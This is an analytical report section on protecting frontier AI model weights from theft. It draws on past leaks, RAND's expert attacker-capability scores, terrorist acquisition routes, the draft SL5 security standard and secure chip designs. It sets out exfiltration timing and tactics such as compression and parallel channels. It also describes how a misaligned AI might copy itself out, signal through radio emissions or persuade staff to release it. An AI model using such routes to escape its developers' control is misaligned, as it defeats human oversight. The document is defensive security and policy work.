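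Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique and that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. In 2025, DeepSeek responded to earlier suspicions by writing that it had not deliberately trained the base model behind its R1 system on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained some of those outputs. This is plausible, since AI-written text is common online, but it does not address Anthropic's later claim about fraudulent accounts.

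Reuters reported in November 2026 that an unnamed American official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A distilled model is an imitation, so it is worth less to a thief than the original model's weights, and the thief still has to pay for training.

Distillation requires collecting a model's answers. An outsider can collect almost none from a model that 20 researchers use in a closed building, but anyone with an account can get them from a public service. The service can close suspicious accounts, but Martindale notes that it is hard to stop a developer from buying other people's conversations with the model. Even perfect security for the weights therefore doesn't contain a model's abilities once the public can use it.

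### Thefts that nobody hears about

These cases became public in ways that make them a biased sample.

| Case | How it came to light | Time since the first known loss or use |
|---|---|---|
| NSA tools | The Shadow Brokers posted them | About three years, though the NSA reportedly knew earlier |
| Buckeye's use of NSA tools | Symantec investigated and published its findings | About three years |
| Vault 7 | WikiLeaks announced it | Almost 11 months |
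| LLaMA | Someone posted a link to the weights | About a week after Meta's announcement |
| Mistral's model | Someone uploaded it to a public website | Unknown |

In four of the five cases, someone published the stolen material. A spy would have kept it secret, and the CIA's investigators admitted that if a state had taken the archive and published nothing, the agency "might still be unaware" of the theft. The NSA did know that tools had been exposed and looked for signs of their use, but apparently found none.

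Suppose every theft by a leaker becomes public but only one in ten thefts by a spy does. If the public knows of four thefts by leakers and one by a spy, the likely totals are four and ten. Leakers would look like the main problem even though spies committed most of the thefts.

Successful protection is also invisible. An agency that stops a thief may not want to reveal how, and one that nobody managed to rob has nothing to announce. Estimating the yearly probability of a breach, q, requires the number of thefts and the number of years during which organisations were guarding something comparable:

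q = thefts / (organisations × years)

Suppose there were four known thefts in ten years. If 20 organisations held secrets of similar value, the yearly risk of theft per organisation, q, is 2%. If 400 did, q is 0.1%. If only one theft in five becomes known, those figures rise to 10% and 0.5%. The same four cases are therefore consistent with yearly risks from 0.1% to 10%. At the low end, five sites could reasonably expect to contain an AI for ten years without a theft, but at the high end at least one theft would be almost certain.

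These cases are mainly useful for showing how thefts happen. Misused access, overshared files and poor monitoring recur, and some of the victims were among the world's most skilled hackers. But the CIA's network was badly run, and Meta had chosen to share its weights, so neither case shows that good security fails. No public case, including the recent intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic, shows an outsider breaking in and stealing the weights of a leading model. That is only mildly reassuring, because such a theft could go unnoticed.

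### Terrorists as buyers and finders

A terrorist group that could never break into an AI company might still get a model from someone who had. Its total chance of obtaining a copy is roughly its own chance of stealing one plus, for every other kind of thief, the chance of a theft multiplied by the chance that the copy then reaches the group. With invented numbers for one year:

| Who takes the model | Chance of theft | Chance that the copy reaches the group | Contribution |
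|---|---|---|---|
| The terrorist group | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| A foreign state | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| A criminal gang | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| An insider who publishes it | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |

The total is about 0.8%, and seven-eighths of it comes from thefts by people other than the terrorists. The real numbers could be very different, but in this example a company that prepared only for a terrorist break-in would ignore most of the risk. It would do more for public safety by stopping the insider, who is less likely to succeed than any other thief except the terrorists but would share the model with everyone.

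Islamic State has already used stolen data that a sympathiser gave it. In 2015 Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, broke into an American company's server and took the personal details of about 1,300 US military and government staff. He passed them to a member of the group, and its supporters published them as a list of people to attack. Ferizi was sentenced to 20 years in prison. The case is better evidence that a sympathiser might give a terrorist group a stolen AI than of what the group could do with it, because using names and addresses takes no technical skill.

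From April 2017, any terrorist could download EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool, for free, and Islamic State had supporters who defaced websites and hijacked social media accounts. Yet there is no public evidence that a terrorist group used the tool for anything like the WannaCry attack. Having a powerful tool was evidently not enough, perhaps because such groups lacked people who could build an attack around it. An AI could lower that barrier, since it can explain its own use and write some of the missing software. But it would need far more computing power than EternalBlue, which ran on an ordinary computer.

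Buying a model would be difficult in other ways. A state has little reason to sell one to terrorists, who might use it against the state itself. A criminal seller would worry about attracting the attention of intelligence services, and a buyer in hiding would have trouble checking that the files were genuine. But a thief can sell the same file repeatedly. The first customer may pay a high price for exclusive access, but later copies cost the seller nothing to make, and any customer can resell or lose one. Someone was still using Buckeye's version of the NSA tools in September 2018, more than a year after the group had apparently disappeared, and Symantec could not tell who it was.

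Each resale also takes time, so a group at the end of the chain might not get a copy until open-weight models, which trail the best models by some months, could already do the same things. If the stolen model were published, terrorists would get it on the same day as everyone else.

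## Expert estimates of who could steal a model

Published cases leave out thefts that nobody discovered or admitted. Some people have seen more than the public record shows, including officials who deal with state hackers and staff who defend AI companies. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* used their judgement to estimate which attackers could carry out which kinds of attack.

### How RAND gathered the estimates

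RAND interviewed 32 experts:

| Type of expert | Number |
|---|---|
| Senior information security staff at leading AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at leading AI companies | 6 |
| Government national security staff specialising in information security | 6 |
| Prominent experts from the information security industry | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations | 4 |
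| Specialists in insider threats | 2 |

Fourteen of the 32 experts worked at AI companies. They know the systems best, but may also judge their employers' defences too favourably. None of the six groups consists of specialists in terrorism or in guarding buildings.

The researchers also read academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage. They compiled a list of 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, in nine categories:

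- running unauthorised code (4 methods);
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords (4);
- undermining the access control system (4);
- bypassing the main security system (3);
- attacks specific to AI (5);
- unusual kinds of access to data or networks (3);
- unauthorised physical access (7);
- supply chain attacks (3);
- human intelligence, such as recruiting or pressuring staff (5).

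RAND included a method if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. Without such evidence, it included a method if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely, or if several said that real cases existed but were not public.

The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each of the five attacker classes. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average.

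### What a score means

The scores run from 1 to 5, and each covers a range of 20 percentage points in the chance that a single operation succeeds. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. The estimates take into account whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

Several assumptions make the scores higher than the chance of a theft from a well-defended company. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only basic security, equivalent to SL1. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. RAND also says each score represents the member of the class most capable of that attack, but the note under its table describes the score as representing an arbitrary member. These two definitions could give quite different numbers for a class as mixed as OC3.

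Suppose a theft requires three independent steps, each with a score of 4. The theft's chance of success is between 0.6³ and 0.8³, or about 22% to 51%. An attacker who could retry a failed step or switch to another method would have a better chance, while stronger security would lower the odds at every step.

The scores are too coarse to supply the missing yearly risk, q, because an attack with a 0.1% chance of success and one with a 19% chance both score 1. They are more useful for comparing attackers than for estimating how long containment would last.

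### How the attacker classes compare

Counting the scores in RAND's table shows how many of the 38 methods are within reach of each class:

| Attacker class | Score of 1 (up to 20%) | Score of 2 or 3 (20–60%) | Score of 4 or 5 (over 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 28 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 23 | 13 | 2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 9 | 16 | 13 |
| OC4: standard state operations | 1 | 19 | 18 |
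| OC5: top-priority state operations | 0 | 9 | 29 |

The number of methods with better than a 60% chance of success rises most sharply from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. Against a company with basic security, a routine state operation (OC4) has only five more such methods than a crime syndicate or an insider (OC3).

RAND says eight methods are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but likely feasible for OC4 or OC5, although nine entries in its table fit that description. These methods include armed break-ins, planting job candidates and building deliberate weaknesses into security products. A method rated "likely infeasible" (a score of 1) could still succeed. If five independent attempts each had a 20% chance of success, there would be a 67% chance that at least one succeeded.

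RAND also used the scores to place each defence on its security scale. A defence against a particular method starts at the lowest level whose matching attacker class scores above 1, so measures aimed specifically at armed break-ins start at SL4, even though RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3. RAND considered other factors too, and SL3 does require data centres to have guards or locks at all times. But a company could meet SL3 without being ready for the heavily armed attackers that American nuclear sites must plan for.

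### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve a large share of the defensive effort. They also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5.

Secrecy probably explains some of the disagreement about states. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An official who has seen such an attack and an engineer who has not could reasonably give different answers, and the official may not be allowed to share the evidence.

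The experts gave similar answers about ordinary hacking but very different ones about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence operations and unusual access to networks. Most agreed that there was substantial uncertainty about attacks specific to AI.

It is hard to say how firmly the experts held their views on terrorists. They mostly agreed about the class that includes terrorist groups, but disagreed about the physical and human methods such groups might favour. RAND's table gives one score for each combination of method and class, so readers can't tell whether the score of 1 for an armed break-in by an OC3 group was unanimous or a compromise.

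### A terrorist group alone, with an insider or with a state

Five methods show how much outside help could change a terrorist group's chances. The scores are RAND's:

| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery or cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to an air-gapped network | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 3 | 5 |

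For a small cell in OC2, only two of the 38 methods score above 3, and bribery and extortion both score 1. A well-resourced group in OC3 has more options, but if the OC3 scores reflect the most capable groups in that class, they probably fit a leading criminal hacking group better than a terrorist one. For digital attacks, the OC3 scores are best read as an upper limit on what most terrorists could do.

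The score for armed break-ins could be too low for terrorists, because it includes the attacker's willingness to accept risk. A group whose members are ready to die might attempt a raid that a criminal gang would not. They would still have to find the right machines, get past any encryption and copy terabytes of data before the police arrived.

An insider would help a terrorist group more than weapons would. OC3 attackers get the same score for bribery and extortion as a state's routine operations. But RAND's attacker classes don't include a skilled outside team working with an employee, which is more dangerous than either alone. The scores of 4 also assume basic security. At SL3, a company would require more than one person to approve sensitive access to the weights, so a terrorist group might have to recruit two people.

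State sponsorship would make planted job candidates and armed break-ins more feasible, but at OC4 it would not make an air-gapped network easier to reach. The score for reaching one rises only at OC5, the level of a state's top-priority operations, and a state is unlikely to use one of those few operations to help a terrorist group.

### Why know-how is harder to contain than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Twenty experts, half of them in person, contributed to a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The researchers also held eight individual interviews.

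The later study identified 44 attack methods in the same nine categories. It describes 38 as inherited from the earlier study and six as new, such as drawing information out of someone in conversation or looking over an employee's shoulder. Those 38 don't exactly match the 38 in the earlier study. For example, the later list leaves out distillation and adds seduction.

Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' memories. Workshop participants said that even some of the most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Their example was the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

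The participants considered human intelligence the most serious threat, and they counted accidental disclosures by employees as part of it. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, giving people only the parts of the secret they need for their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection for know-how, matched to the same attacker classes. At the highest level, researchers could work on the most sensitive ideas only at approved secure sites, with on-site living quarters and restrictions on travel. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures were worth the cost, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential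 against states.

A thief can run stolen weights immediately. Stolen know-how is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers to train models, but it could improve every model they train. A terrorist group would therefore usually gain less from know-how than from weights, although it could sell the know-how to someone better equipped.

### Reproducing a guarded model

Rivals can build a similar model without touching the original. They may learn the techniques from a departing employee, discover them independently or train on the original's answers. Better techniques also make the task cheaper over time. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, the cost of matching a model after t months would be roughly

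C(t) = C(0) × 2^(-t/8)

where C(0) is the cost today and chip prices stay the same. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $12.5 million in two years and $1.6 million in four. Even perfect security for the weights would then only delay the spread of the model's abilities.

The formula covers only the computing cost of a single training run, which is part of the total expense. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final run of its V3 model, but analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Aum Shinrikyo's reported $1 billion in assets might have covered hardware spending on that scale, but the sect would also have needed to secretly assemble a large team of AI engineers.

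Distillation gives some indication of how well RAND's 2024 scores have lasted. RAND scored it 2 for standard state operations and 3 for top-priority ones. American agencies have since accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. In November 2026, the chairmen of two congressional committees concluded in a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities extracted from American models.

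This is an imperfect test, because RAND was scoring how much a method contributes to acquiring a model's weights, and a distilled model may reproduce only some of the original's abilities. But it suggests that the scores for distillation were too low or soon became outdated. RAND had marked distillation as one of seven methods whose nature could change very rapidly, along with the other four attacks specific to AI, social engineering and password cracking.

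### How reliable the estimates are

Combining experts' scores can hide disagreement. If half the experts scored an attack 5 and half scored it 1, the median would be 3, a score none of them gave. Showing the experts draft scores may also have drawn their answers towards the draft.

RAND disregarded opinions that evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attackers could not do something it had already done several times. This is sensible, but it mostly corrects scores that are too low, because a lack of known cases can't prove that an attack is impossible.

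RAND accepted a few advanced attack methods on the word of experts who could not point to public cases. Excluding such testimony would have left out much of what states can do, but outsiders cannot tell whether an official's experience was typical. The experts themselves rarely get the feedback that would improve their judgement, because many thefts never come to light.

RAND says the scores may understate the threat, partly because attackers may have methods the experts have never encountered and because a state that has already built its tools can reuse them at little extra cost.

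The 2026 scores for know-how are not directly comparable with those from 2024. Participants answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. The scores therefore reflect how many participants considered an attack feasible, not how likely it was to succeed. If every participant thought an attack had a 55% chance of success and answered yes, it could score 5, but it would score 3 on the 2024 scale. Only one of the 20 participants was listed as an expert in AI research.

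Both sets of scores also predate the AI agents that can now help people break into computer systems. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reported such help in a bug-hunting exercise. RAND defines its attacker classes partly by the number and skill of the people involved. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, says cyberattacks have rarely had broad strategic effects partly because it is hard to assemble enough experts.

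If AI agents can replace some of those experts, a small group could carry out attacks usually limited to a higher capacity class. A group that moved from OC2 to OC3 would have 13 methods with better than a 60% chance of success, up from two. Three of the 11 additional methods depend on bribery, extortion or physical access, where AI agents would probably help less. Defenders can use AI agents too, so the overall effect on the risk of theft is uncertain.

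The 2026 study did not rescore the theft of weights, and newer assessments cover the defenders' security. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates leading AI companies at roughly SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites a Financial Times report that reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

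If those assessments are right, the 2024 scores overstate what a terrorist group could do alone against either company, because the scores assume a target at SL1. The assessments are much less reassuring about a group backed by a capable state, since SL3 is not meant to stop state operations. The newer opinions are not entirely independent of the older ones, because Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more, was among the experts RAND thanked in 2024.

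## Designs meant to stop the most capable states

SL5 is the security level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. To reach it from SL3, a company would have to redesign the places where it trains and runs its models. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started work in March 2025, is writing a standard for this with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published as version 0.1 in March 2026. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, so that companies can have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and be able to switch to it within six months.

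The assumed attacker is RAND's OC5, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose AI can almost do AI research by itself. They expect such a model to be worth more for the company's own research than as a public service, so they can propose cutting the model off from the internet.

RAND's levels concern the theft of weights. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect models against alteration and disruption, and to protect research code, training data and model outputs. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Lisa Thiergart*, the task force she leads aims to keep unsafe models away from hostile states and non-state groups, and to contain AI long enough to develop better safety methods.

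### The layers and what they stop

The measures differ in how well they would prevent theft, release and tampering:

| Layer | Theft | Release | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | Strong against remote thieves | Strong, unless an insider makes a connection | Strong against remote attackers |
| Weight enclaves | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Limit on outgoing data | Strong, except against portable drives | Stops the AI from copying itself out, but not from sending messages | None |
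| Shielded buildings | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Chips that decrypt weights only internally | Strong, once such chips exist | Little | Strong against altered programs |
| Vetting and two-person rules | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Supply-chain checks | Partial | Little | Partial |

The network has no outside connections, but it can span several sites, such as a distant data centre and an office in San Francisco. The encrypted links between sites each use two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic. Because there is no internet connection to switch on, a sympathiser on the staff can't release the AI just by changing a setting.

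Weight enclaves are isolated parts of this network, and only systems inside them can use the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network connects it to another enclave. Programs run there only if they have passed tests and carry a cryptographic signature, and nobody may write and run code on the spot. Experiments that an AI designs run in a confined environment outside the enclave. An intruder who took over a researcher's computer might therefore be able to question the model, but could not read its weights or easily change the software around it. Enclaves are less effective at stopping people from freeing the model, because it still exchanges messages with them and could try to persuade them to free it.

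The buildings follow American intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, and staff may not bring in wireless devices. Double-door entrances stop people from following an employee in, as a man did at Anthropic's lobby. Computers give off faint radio signals from which a listener can sometimes recover data, so racks with protected models need metal enclosures that cut the signals' power to one ten-billionth. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI might deliberately vary these signals to communicate with someone outside.

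Weights are most exposed while a computer is using them. In an ordinary server, whoever controls the main processor may be able to read the AI chips' memory. Under the draft, each chip receives encrypted data and blocks the server's access to its memory before decrypting anything. It encrypts the results before restoring access. The chips must also encrypt what they send one another and run only signed programs.

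Current chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and that commercial designs do not cover physical attacks. An attacker might also combine individually harmless operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. A chip could prevent this by checking the order of operations, or the company could allow only larger blocks of operations that it has verified as a whole.

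Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances, and the two highest levels also require interviews with the person and their references. Only weight custodians, the highest level, may enter protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian, which applies the nuclear two-person rule to data.

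Suppose a site has 50 custodians, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to help an outsider. There is about a 5% chance that at least one is willing, but about a 0.1% chance that at least two are. The benefit of requiring two custodians to act together would be smaller in practice, because a spy can recruit friends, and sympathisers may persuade each other.

Supply-chain checks cover companies several steps removed from the AI developer. The developer tests samples of new chips, inspects important parts with methods such as X-rays, and looks for counterfeits. These checks mainly guard against tampering, although a rigged component could also help someone steal the AI.

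Training data counts as a supply too. Data from outside is held in a separate area for automatic screening, and people review at least some of what the screening flags.

### How long a model takes to leave

A hardware limit on outgoing data would slow a theft from an enclave even if nobody noticed it. If the file has S bytes and the limit is b bits per second, copying it takes

t = 8S / b

Transferring a two-terabyte model out takes about 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second and about 185 days at one megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the bandwidth limit, and leave each company to choose one that suits its model and expected attackers.

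The delay also gives monitoring more chances to work. If the guards have a 2% chance of noticing the theft each day, a thief who needs 185 days will go unnoticed only about 2% of the time, while one who needs 4.4 hours will almost always succeed.

Thieves have ways to save time. If the company stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief might round it to four, making the file a quarter of the size at some cost in quality. If two enclaves hold the same model, the thief could take half from each. But a thief who wants to blend in with normal traffic can use only part of the connection. With a compression factor c, n parallel channels and a usable share f of each channel, the time becomes

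t = 8S / (b × c × n × f)

| Method of removing two terabytes | Time |
|---|---|
| One channel at 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| One channel at 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| The same, with the file compressed to a quarter | 46 days |
| Compressed, through two such channels | 23 days |
| Compressed, through a tenth of the capacity of both channels | 231 days |
| A portable drive that writes 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes, plus the walk out |

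Compression and a second channel together make the theft eight times as fast. The company can offset this by cutting the network limit to an eighth, but no network limit affects copying to a portable drive. The rules for protected buildings call for a response to an alarm within five minutes where secret material is in the open, which could interrupt armed raiders before they finished copying. An insider who sets off no alarm would have more time, so the company also depends on searches, disabled ports and a second person in the room.

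The limit also makes network connections between enclaves too slow for large files, so enclaves have to exchange these files on encrypted disks. The company then has to guard the keys to the disks as carefully as the weights. Nuclear material has often gone missing in transit, so these deliveries would be an obvious target.

Smaller secrets could still get out. Thiergart (2025) noted in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres, that a valuable research secret may be just a few lines of code. The exchanges in Anthropic's complaint about distillation came to roughly 64 gigabytes, which would take about six days to send at one megabit per second. The same connection could carry about 30,000 tokens a second, more than enough for an AI to send instructions to an accomplice. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and letting out only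 what people need, which would also give anyone trying to distill the model less data to train on.

### Sealing the weights inside a device

Better chips could protect weights even from someone with access to the servers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) is a research agenda that draws on the views of more than 20 experts. Of the priorities they considered, the experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a "secure weight module" eighth.

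Confidential computing runs a program in an isolated part of a processor. The processor can prove which program it is running before anyone sends it the key to the weights. Chip makers and cloud companies already sell it, but Gekker and colleagues warn that it was not built to withstand a long attack by a leading state. Confidential computing relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights. If there were 30 components, each with an independent 1% chance of a usable flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw would be 26%.

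A secure weight module would be a single device that stores the weights and does all the computing with them. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few commands, for sending in a question and receiving an answer. Fixed circuits would carry the weights to the parts that do the calculations but not to the output. If someone opened the case, the device could erase its sensitive data, much as some nuclear weapons disable themselves after too many wrong codes.

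Such a module would make theft much harder even for an insider, and storing the weights in write-once memory would hinder tampering. The module would do little to prevent release, because the AI could still act through its answers if someone connected the device to the internet. Someone could also use those answers for distillation. Gekker and colleagues suggest adding noise to the answers or leaving out details, but preventing distillation remains an unsolved problem.

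Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states needs another 18 months to four years of development, and Gekker and colleagues think a complete module is probably several years away. Their proposed chip would run only finished models, so the weights would need other protection during training.

Simpler ways of tying weights to approved hardware are also at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company OPAQUE demonstrated its system with synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

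### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough. Companies can use only information lawfully available to them, while government investigators can look further into someone's foreign contacts and finances. RAND's experts gave OC5 attackers the highest score for bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate, so a weakness in vetting could undermine several other layers. The task force has not settled how to screen foreign staff or how closely companies may monitor employees in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

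Poisoned training data is even harder to defend against. The best available detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. Limiting outgoing data does not help, because poisoned data enters with the enormous amounts of incoming data that training requires. The draft therefore offers weaker protection against tampering than against theft.

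Long-distance links between sites may be impossible to secure against a leading state, even with several encryption devices. In that case, companies would have to carry most data by hand, and training one model across several sites might become impractical. Thiergart and colleagues mention exchanging drives once a day as a speculative solution.

The draft treats a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. The draft has no measures specifically for this threat, but Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against it to overlap considerably with those against states. The overlap is clearest for self-copying, because the limit on outgoing data applies whether a spy or the AI starts the transfer.

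There is less overlap when AI writes and checks the code. The task force has in mind a company where AI would do much of the research, so AI could write many of the programs that enter the enclaves. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI agents can produce software faster than people can review it. Having a second AI review the code would be weaker than a two-person rule, because both AIs might share blind spots or fall for the same trick.

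### Whether anyone can build it in time

The case for meeting the 2028 or 2029 target rests partly on measures that already exist. Governments have long used isolated networks, shielded rooms and security clearances. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that lets American agencies train and run customised AI models on isolated systems. The service shows that people can work with AI behind an air gap, but because the customised models start from NVIDIA's open models, it is not evidence that people could keep a leading model from a determined state.

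The task force is also building prototypes of SL5 data centres with AI companies, according to MATS, a research training programme. In May 2025 the task force's leader, Lisa Thiergart, said the work was really hard and the industry was probably about three years late. She still thought the work could succeed, and expected that even partial success would make attacks much more expensive.

The opposing view is that nobody can protect a file in daily use from a state that wants it badly enough. People have to repair the machines, update the software and replace staff who leave. A state can spend years looking for a weakness in these activities and needs to succeed only once. Companies might also adopt the cheaper measures, skip the more burdensome ones and claim the result is equivalent. The CIA's network had met every official requirement before Joshua Schulte stole its archive. Hendrycks and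 colleagues also considered security against the most capable states implausible.

The two sides are partly judging different goals, since RAND's definition of SL5 doesn't require stopping every top-priority operation. Suppose an SL5 system defeats four out of five. The risk of theft is then 20% if one operation takes place in two years, and 89% if ten take place over a decade. SL5 could therefore be a reasonable way to protect a model for two years but a poor way to protect it indefinitely.

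They also disagree about timing. Gekker and colleagues estimate that SL5 will take at least five years, which from their publication date means 2031 at the earliest, and will require active support from national security agencies. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives a similar estimate of five years of research and development. Three of the people behind the July agenda work at Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of the agenda's recommendations, including partnerships with government. But RAND put the agenda through independent review, and wanting to sell security services is not an obvious reason to lengthen the estimate.

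The later date seems more realistic for the whole design. A company that started building now might have an air gap, enclaves, transfer limits and shielded rooms by 2029, but chips that resist a state's physical attacks would probably arrive later. The 2029 system would fall short of SL5, but a terrorist group would still find it extremely hard to defeat without help from an insider or a state.

Even a finished site would be hard to test. Gekker and colleagues write that no commercial testing service can fully imitate an OC5 attacker, so a company could meet the standard without knowing whether its site would withstand one. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance that provides. Official guidance is also unfinished. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, started a project on security controls for AI,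 including a set for developers, and was still working on it in October 2026.

### What a locked-down laboratory costs

Researchers would work more slowly if they had to get every program tested and signed before running it near the weights. Thiergart said in 2025 that restricting access to information as strictly as secret American programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She added that government clearances take too long, that many of the companies' technical staff are not American citizens, and that few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert.

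Suppose a company is L months ahead of its nearest rival, and security slows its research by a fraction s while the rival continues at the old speed. The rival catches up after

T = L / s

months. A six-month lead lasts 30 months with a 20% slowdown, but only 12 months with a 50% slowdown. A theft could end the lead immediately, so the slower pace may still be worthwhile if the company would otherwise probably lose its weights much sooner. The calculation leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to other people, which a company may not count when deciding how much security to buy.

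Some preparation costs little. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short piece addressed to a chief information security officer, suggests installing extra network cables before anyone needs them. A company could also monitor which websites consenting employees use, to learn what an air gap would disrupt.

Lost revenue may be a bigger obstacle than slower research, because the company could not offer the protected model to the public from an isolated network. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether companies could still run models for users at SL5. The company could sell a weaker model from a separate network, but a rival with lower security could sell its best one.

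Locking down a model would also reduce outside scrutiny. The model may be known only to a small staff who have promised to keep its details secret, whereas thousands of independent users examine a public model. If the company concealed dangerous behaviour, outsiders would have little chance of finding out.

*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes, as a partial solution, secure rooms in universities and cities with many AI companies, where auditors could examine a model freely but could not carry papers or drives in or out. The auditors would see results on a screen, which is a slow way to steal weights. A screen showing 2,000 new characters of text a second would take about 32 years to display a two-terabyte file. Gekker and colleagues similarly recommend vetted assessors and strict rules for handling data, so that companies can't cite trade secrets to refuse an audit. But the company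 or the government would still decide who gets into the room.

Restricting access also gives more power to those who keep it. Two-person rules protect against one rogue custodian, but not against a chief executive or government official who can give orders to both custodians. Giving fewer people access reduces the risk that one of them releases the AI by mistake, but also leaves fewer people who could object if the AI's owners misuse it. Splitting the keys between the company and an independent body might help. Gekker and colleagues say that deciding who creates and holds a module's keys has significant policy implications, and want developers to address the question early.

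Governments would gain some of that power. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Gekker and colleagues think only governments can provide secure sites and counterintelligence on the necessary scale. Companies also have little commercial reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits the public.

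Government help does not guarantee security, since the NSA and the CIA both lost control of their own hacking tools. That help could also end after an election, or come with demands about how the company uses its AI. Rival states might take a heavily guarded laboratory for a military project. If they followed the deterrence plan of Hendrycks and colleagues, effective SL5 security would leave them fewer covert ways to sabotage the laboratory, so they might rely more on open attacks.

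## Break-in tests, security reviews and incidents at AI companies

Until someone builds an SL5 laboratory, the most capable models depend on the defences AI companies have now. The companies publish some of their plans for stopping thieves, and in 2026 outsiders tested a few of their defences.

### The attackers that companies plan for

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the third level, ASL-3, which the company first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3's security rules are meant to make model weights hard to steal. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, they covered attacks by hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods.

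The security standard in the same policy did not cover the employees whom a terrorist group would most want to recruit. Anthropic (2026), in its record of changes to the policy, explains that the standard originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025 the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Insiders counted as sophisticated, whatever their skill, if they had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. The standard therefore did not cover an ordinary engineer with the right permissions, or a terrorist group that recruited one.

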